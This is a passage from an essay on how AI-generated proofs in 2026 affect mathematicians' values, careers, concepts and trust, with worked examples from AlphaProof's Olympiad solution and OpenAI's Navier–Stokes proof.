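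Credit and labour also affect what mathematicians decide matters. Ochigame uses the term "boundary formation" for the way a profession excludes certain work as not really its own. Williamson found this consoling, because it suggested that colleagues who dismissed computation were protecting their status more than judging its quality. Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Williamson's machine learning and Johan Commelin's formal proofs as examples of work that mathematicians call computer science and computer scientists call mathematics. The number theorist Andrew Granville disagreed, regarding both as entirely mathematics, but he conceded that Commelin's achievements were hard to make out from much of what people had written about them.

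It had been unclear whether anyone could get an academic job for that sort of work, but Commelin is now an assistant professor at Utrecht and directs the Mathlib Initiative. In 2022 many mathematicians did not consider such work part of mathematics, yet four years later it was indispensable for certifying the Riemann proof.

### Teaching and the case for optimism

Harris welcomed Venkatesh's attention to value because it lets people see mathematics as "a complex way of life" instead of an industry that supplies theorems to a hypothetical market. He means that mathematics is inseparable from its institutions, its history and the stories mathematicians tell about it. This view does not imply that mathematicians are redundant if a machine produces more theorems than they do.

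Yet Harris saw a more immediate danger in the automation of teaching. Universities employ most mathematicians because students need lecturers and teaching assistants, and those salaries also support research. If software took over the teaching, universities would no longer need most of their mathematicians, even if their theorems were good and machines could prove few of them. The people who negotiate the value of results would then lose their jobs.

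The alarm of 2026 came from research instead, but Harris's point about budgets applies there too. A respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and her colleagues imagined an administrator choosing between $2,000 of AI tokens for a professor and a postdoc at $40,000 a year, and did not trust the administrator to choose well.

Avigad had been very optimistic in public, telling people that "it's just technology; we are still in charge". After the symposium he granted that the pessimists had good reasons. He compared mathematical software to smartphones, which were too useful to stop but might have done less harm if people had thought ahead. His optimism depends on mathematicians having enough control over the software to act on such foresight. They have a great deal of control over Lean's library, which they built, but very little over the leading language models.

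### Evidence from 2026

Lehalle, citing the editors of *ESAIM: Probability and Statistics*, reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed journals and that several have stopped considering new manuscripts. In 2018 the mathematician André Joyal looked forward to software that would check proofs and leave referees to decide whether a result was interesting. Now that proofs are easier to produce, referees have far more results to judge. The suspensions show that editors are short of time, but they aren't evidence that editors want different things from a paper. They still close one of the places where mathematicians reach consensus on what matters.

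The survey is harder to interpret. Brandenberger and colleagues, three mathematicians at MIT, collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of continuing in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. The question was only about the direction of the change, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has given up.

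The sample was also not random. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Most respondents worked in the United States, and about 85% were graduate students. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's mass release of results on October 6. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check.

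The 69.9% is evidence of pressure on careers, since people can expect to leave even if their values haven't changed. The written answers are better evidence about values. One respondent feared that AI had "cheapened" papers that had taken countless hours. Another now found technical proofs meaningless and had turned to more conceptual work. A third was relieved, expecting new results to count for less and the pressure to publish to ease. Several described changes in practice that have more to do with fear of competition than with values, such as avoiding well-known conjectures or keeping open problems out of their papers. The written answers show that AI has changed what some young mathematicians value, but they can't show how many.

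Two public declarations set out what the profession says it values. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) came out on June 2, and the International Mathematical Union endorses it. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in September 2025, and Harris and Ochigame were in the working group that wrote it. The group wants to preserve values including evaluation by "shared standards of depth, difficulty, and significance", so difficulty is still an official criterion. The group fears that mathematicians will start to favour questions because machines can handle them.

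Venkatesh and his fellow organisers of the same conference made a similar point in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues, 2026), where they wrote, "Means reshape ends". They also reported that the participants did not share one set of values. Some looked forward to leaving the tedious parts of proof-writing to computers, while others thought those parts might be essential to the craft. The organisers recommended that mathematicians create their own benchmarks, so that AI developers at least know what the profession cares about.

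On September 11, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields medalists published a much angrier statement, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". More than 7,400 researchers endorsed it within days, according to Quanta Magazine, more than had signed the Leiden Declaration in three months. Terence Tao signed both. The medalists object to AI companies using unsolved problems as a benchmark. They describe solving problems as a tool and a proxy for the real aim of conceptual understanding, as the Chinese business news service Yicai reported in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026).

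This is very nearly Venkatesh's argument about difficulty, and it comes from people who won their medals largely by solving hard problems. They may always have believed it. But as long as solving a famous problem usually produced new ideas, mathematicians could reward the solution without distinguishing it from the ideas. Of the evidence from 2026, the statement is the clearest sign that leading mathematicians are revising how much credit a solution deserves. It is weaker evidence about the thousands who endorsed it, since many may have been objecting mainly to the companies' conduct.

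Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the medalists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues, much as Ochigame had, that mathematicians have repeatedly changed their minds about what counts as understanding or even as a valid proof. That history makes another change likely, but it does not show that mathematicians should welcome one whose pace AI companies set.

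Gowers did not sign either. His post *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with his attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at the age of about 11. He started with cubes, unaware that Euler had settled that case more than two hundred years earlier. He made no progress on the theorem, but he discovered that repeatedly taking differences between neighbouring *n*th powers eventually gives a constant, *n*!. It did him no harm that Euler had got there first, but a doctoral student whose problem had already been solved would have had to find another topic.

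## How machines could change mathematical concepts and understanding

In his first essay, Venkatesh was not very worried about insight without proof, because physicists had long supplied mathematicians with it. In 1991, for instance, string theorists predicted how many curves of each degree lie on a certain geometric space, using arguments that mathematicians would not have accepted as a proof. Mathematicians later proved the formula and learned a great deal from doing so. In 2026, by contrast, AI produced proofs of the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results that Lean has checked but that came with little explanation. Mathematicians know the results are true and are still trying to understand why.

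Venkatesh's second essay, *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), is the better guide to this situation. Much of it is about concepts, a word he uses loosely for specialised terms such as "group" or "Hilbert space". Gamburd distinguishes the two essays only in his endnotes. The overnight machine and the remark about physicists come from the first essay, and the idea that machines compete with concepts, and might leave mathematicians unable to understand one another, comes from the second.

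### What concepts do for people

Concepts save effort. For example, suppose *f*, *g* and *h* are functions, and *g* is within distance 1 of both *f* and *h*. Then *f* and *h* are at most 2 apart, and if they are exactly 2 apart, *g* is halfway between them. Proving this with integrals takes some work. With the concept of a Hilbert space, mathematicians can treat the functions as points, and the result is as obvious as it is for three dots on paper.

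Concepts also help people communicate, and this may require a different version of a concept from the one used in research. Venkatesh and two colleagues worked out much of the theory of "hyperspherical varieties" from a jumble of examples and expected properties. They later wrote down five axioms for readers who did not share their background.

Concepts and machines both save effort, so in Venkatesh's words they "compete for a similar function". He gives the example of an elaborate theory that he and a co-author built to decide whether a single sign was plus or minus. He likes the theory, but they would not have developed it if a machine could have found the sign.

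An older example in the essay suggests what mathematicians could lose. In the nineteenth century Heinrich Weber studied elliptic modular functions, a family of highly symmetric functions that matter in number theory. Modern textbooks express them all in terms of one function, *j*. Weber often used three others, which are redundant but much easier to calculate by hand. At √−11, the value of one of Weber's three is a root of *x*³ − 2*x*² + 2*x* − 2, while the value of *j* is a root of a cubic with a fifteen-digit coefficient. Anyone with a computer can ignore that difference, so Weber might never have bothered with his three functions if he had had one. But in 1952 Kurt Heegner, a schoolteacher, used the relations between those functions to solve a famous problem of Gauss's.

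Mathematicians disregarded Heegner's proof until after his death. Venkatesh thinks the reasons may have included a change in fashion away from Weber's explicit style, doubts about gaps in Weber's work, and Heegner's status as an outsider. Algebraists rewrote their subject several times in the twentieth century, and older mathematicians complained each time. Pure mathematicians and numerical analysts still teach linear algebra so differently that few pure mathematicians know the QR algorithm, a standard way to compute eigenvalues.

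Venkatesh suggests that machines could trigger a rewriting so complete that mathematicians of today and of the near future would be "almost mutually unintelligible, at least without a great effort". His historical examples make this plausible, though he says they are not direct evidence about machines. People devised the languages in those examples for other people to think in, and somebody could always translate. A language that mathematicians adopted because it worked well with machines would have a different purpose.

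### One Olympiad problem, two proofs

Venkatesh compares how a person and a machine use concepts, using a problem from the 2024 Olympiad that AlphaProof solved. The problem is to find all positive integers *a* and *b* such that the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* is the same for every large enough *n*. The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1, where both numbers are always 2. The pair *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, for example, fails because the second number is always 3, and 2ⁿ + 1 is a multiple of 3 only when *n* is odd, so the greatest common divisor alternates between 3 and 1.

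AlphaProof's solution uses remainders after division by *ab* + 1, a number that does not appear in the question. Venkatesh leaves out the details, but this choice makes the proof short. Neither *a* nor *b* shares a factor with *ab* + 1, so by a theorem of Euler's there is a number *k* for which *a*ᵏ and *b*ᵏ both leave remainder 1.

First take a large *n* that is one less than a multiple of *k*. Then *a* times *a*ⁿ leaves remainder 1 when divided by *m*, and so does *a* times −*b*, because *ab* is one less than *m*. So *a*ⁿ and −*b* leave the same remainder, which means that *m* divides *a*ⁿ + *b*. By symmetry, *m* also divides *b*ⁿ + *a*, so it divides the greatest common divisor of the two numbers. If that divisor is eventually constant, *m* must divide it for every large *n*.

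If *n* is a large multiple of *k*, both powers leave remainder 1, so *m* has to divide *b* + 1 and *a* + 1. But *ab* + 1 is too big to divide *b* + 1 unless *a* = 1, or to divide *a* + 1 unless *b* = 1. In the example above, *m* is 3 and *k* is 2, which is why odd and even values of *n* behave differently.

Venkatesh instead worked with one prime *p* at a time, as number theorists do by reflex. Remainders modulo a prime allow division and a kind of logarithm, so he could use school algebra. If *p* divides both numbers, then *a*ⁿ ≡ −*b* and *b*ⁿ ≡ −*a*, where ≡ means "leaves the same remainder as". Let α, β and π be the logarithms of *a*, *b* and −1. The two conditions become *n*α = β + π and *n*β = α + π. Multiplying the first by β and the second by α gives β² + πβ = α² + πα, so the quadratic *x*² + π*x* has the same value at α and β. Its graph is symmetric, so this happens when α + β = −π,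 which means that *p* divides *ab* + 1.

From that, he knew where to look for problems. He found that no odd prime can divide *ab* + 1, so it must be a power of 2, and an argument modulo 4 shows that it equals 2. His first version contained a mistake. Arithmetic with the logarithms is done modulo *p* − 1, where division can fail, but he had divided anyway. He noticed the mistake only when he wrote out the argument for the essay.

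The two proofs are closely related. Working modulo a product of different primes is essentially the same as working modulo each of them separately, so AlphaProof's proof covers all the prime factors of *ab* + 1 at once. Venkatesh's algebra explains where *ab* + 1 comes from, while AlphaProof's proof uses it without explanation. He wonders whether the program tried many moduli and kept one that worked.

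The example suggests that a correct proof can leave out the part that people learn from. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that AlphaProof's formally correct Olympiad solutions had "numerous redundant or inexplicable steps". The example is weak evidence that machines reason in an alien way, because modular arithmetic is a human concept and a well-trained contestant could have written the proof with *ab* + 1.

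Sometimes the theorem itself is of little use to people. The usual definition of a group has a few short axioms, which say for instance that every element has an inverse. William McCune used OTTER, a program from Argonne National Laboratory, to prove that a single axiom is enough:

*x* · (*y* · (((*z* · *z*⁻¹) · (*u* · *y*)⁻¹) · *x*))⁻¹ = *u*

In any group, everything on the left cancels except *u*. Surprisingly, this equation implies all the usual axioms. The proof takes about thirty lines, and it is very hard to see how each line follows from the one before. Smaller steps would be easier to follow, but there would be too many of them. "I could never use this definition in my course," Venkatesh writes. The definition has the fewest axioms possible, but it gives a student no idea what a group is for.

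### The tests of Sarnak and Gowers

Peter Sarnak's AlphaZero Test, in which a prover with no outside theory faces the Ramanujan conjecture, bears on whether concepts are necessary for mathematics or only for mathematicians. In 1916 Srinivasa Ramanujan multiplied out the infinite product *x*(1 − *x*)²⁴(1 − *x*²)²⁴(1 − *x*³)²⁴… and studied the coefficients, which begin 1, −24, 252. He conjectured that, for any prime *p*, the coefficient of *x*ᵖ has absolute value at most 2*p*¹¹ᐟ². A school student can understand this statement, but Pierre Deligne's 1974 proof depends on decades of work in algebraic geometry.

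According to Gamburd, Sarnak described the test in a lecture in Bangalore in January 2025 and again in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in August 2026. He had begun to take the subject seriously after his former student Jacob Tsimerman asked what would change his mind, and after a later conversation with Venkatesh. Sarnak expects the prover to fail because theories "allow mathematicians to understand and communicate ideas and proofs", though with access to the literature it would answer at once. He thinks such provers will extend human theories much as the chess program Stockfish extends human chess theory. If he is wrong, he says, "we will have to rethink what mathematics is".

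How much mathematicians would have to rethink depends on how the machine found its proof. If it invented something like Deligne's algebraic geometry, that would suggest that any good reasoner would need such concepts to solve the problem. A long proof without them would suggest that people need them mainly because human memory is limited.

Timothy Gowers proposed a test that also works for systems trained on human mathematics. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reported that in a post of August 12, 2026, he called these systems' results "extraordinarily impressive" and accepted that the systems could prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples. He was waiting for methods that are "new and surprising but that with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". The methods should also be hard to find by accident. Gowers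 admits that he cannot say exactly what would qualify. Mathematicians cannot use Lean to apply this test, because a method comes to seem natural only after people have read the proof and used its ideas.

One result from the spring of 2026 comes fairly close. Liam Price, working with a language model, obtained a solution to an Erdős problem, number 1196 in a public list. Other mathematicians cleaned it up, and eight people, including Price and Terence Tao, expanded it into a paper. Gamburd reports that its key idea also gives a cleaner proof of another Erdős conjecture. One would hope a natural method had such further uses, though it took several people to make the idea clear.

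### Granville on trust

Andrew Granville raised the question of trust earlier, in a reply to Venkatesh's first essay. Granville (2023) writes in *Proof in the Time of Machines* that mathematicians believe a proof when experts can follow its strategy and fit it into what they already know. The experts look for ideas to use in their own work rather than checking every line, and by the end they can usually repair small errors and adapt the argument to other problems.

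Granville compares a formal proof to a child who keeps asking "Why?" until the answers reach the axioms. He asks whether anyone should believe the software's report that the proof is correct more than a child believes "Because I told you so." The comparison is a little unfair, since anyone can run the checker and inspect its code. He also worries, with better reason, that programs and chips have faults, and that an error in a formal system could cast doubt on many results at once. He recommends checking each proof with different software on different hardware.

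Lean's users later did much of this for the Riemann proof. But Granville also asked for informative proofs, preferably more than one for each theorem, and no checker can supply those. Klowden and Tao write that human proofs have a "smell" that lets experts sense early on where the difficulty lies and whether the strategy is sound. A system trained only on formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that pass every check but teach very little.

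In 1999, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, a machine that could decide any mathematical statement typed into it, as Enayat (2026) recalls in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. Rav thought that proofs carry methods, strategies and connections to other problems, and that a theorem is only a summary of them. Mathematicians with PYTHIAGORA would have only the summaries. Lean proofs are better than that because they contain the methods, which people can try to extract.

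### Reading the Navier–Stokes proof

At first, hardly anyone could say what OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof contained. Four days after its release, nobody had published a refereed independent verification, according to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026). On September 20, when nobody was yet known to have read the proof, Gamburd contrasted it with Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's August work, whose main ideas Buckmaster had explained to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

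The contrast is real but less simple than it looks. Alpöge and Buckmaster's August results were about other equations, including Euler's, which leave out viscosity. They had also used machines, and they ranked their first draft as the worst-written in mathematical history. Tao could follow the ideas because Buckmaster understood them and could answer questions. In September, nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for its proof.

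Two mathematicians at Fudan University in Shanghai soon took on that job. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote the first half of the argument in September. They finished in November with Lei and Ren (2026), *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. They call their version "readable and accessible" and claim no original contribution, although they simplified some steps and added a new model to explain the core of the flow. Their version is more than 280 pages long, compared with 166 pages for OpenAI's.

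In their account, the collapsing vortex does not quite satisfy the equations, because some of the momentum in a ring around its axis is unaccounted for. The proof corrects this by adding "pulses", which are small, rapid ripples. The velocity in a ripple averages to nearly zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which need not average to zero. (Similarly, cos *x* averages to 0 but cos² *x* averages to ½.) Shear in the main flow amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it, so it stays confined to a small region and a short time.

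Doubling a pulse's height quadruples the momentum it carries, and reversing the pulse leaves that momentum unchanged, so pulses can supply momentum only in a limited range of directions. The momentum missing from the collapsing flow must therefore lie in that range. Repeated corrections shrink the remaining error until it is smooth enough to count as an external force on the fluid, which the Clay Institute's statement of the problem allows. The September proof leaves open whether a fluid with no force on it can blow up.

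Lei and Ren also compare the two methods. Alpöge and Buckmaster build finer and finer layers of oscillation, each amplified by the flow already constructed. In OpenAI's proof, the oscillations instead repair a flow that is already collapsing. Buckmaster believes the company's run followed the same programme as his, while Alpöge thought its proof looked more like a different Euler proof of theirs.

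Other specialists have begun to find out what the construction depends on. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that a broad class of flows like OpenAI's cannot blow up if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness. OpenAI's construction therefore needs a force that is smooth but not analytic.

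People now understand the machine's proof fairly well without needing a new language for it. Lei and Ren explain the pulses by comparing them with convex integration, in which mathematicians had already used oscillations to produce a chosen average stress. So far, this counts against the drastic rewriting that Venkatesh imagined. It also makes the proof a reasonable candidate for Gowers's test. The pulses seem natural enough with hindsight, but their closeness to known techniques makes them less surprising.

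The Riemann proof will be much harder to read than the Navier–Stokes proof, which took Lei and Ren about two months to rewrite. It is more than 250,000 pages long, about 1,500 times the length of the Navier–Stokes proof. Gamburd mentions an even longer unread proof from 2016, about colouring whole numbers, that fills almost 200 terabytes. But few mathematicians needed to know why that theorem was true, whereas number theorists have spent more than a century trying to understand the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's letter gives them the main idea. To follow the whole argument, they will need a far shorter version, and shortening it that much will probably take new concepts. If a machine supplies those concepts, mathematicians will have to learn the language it uses to express them.
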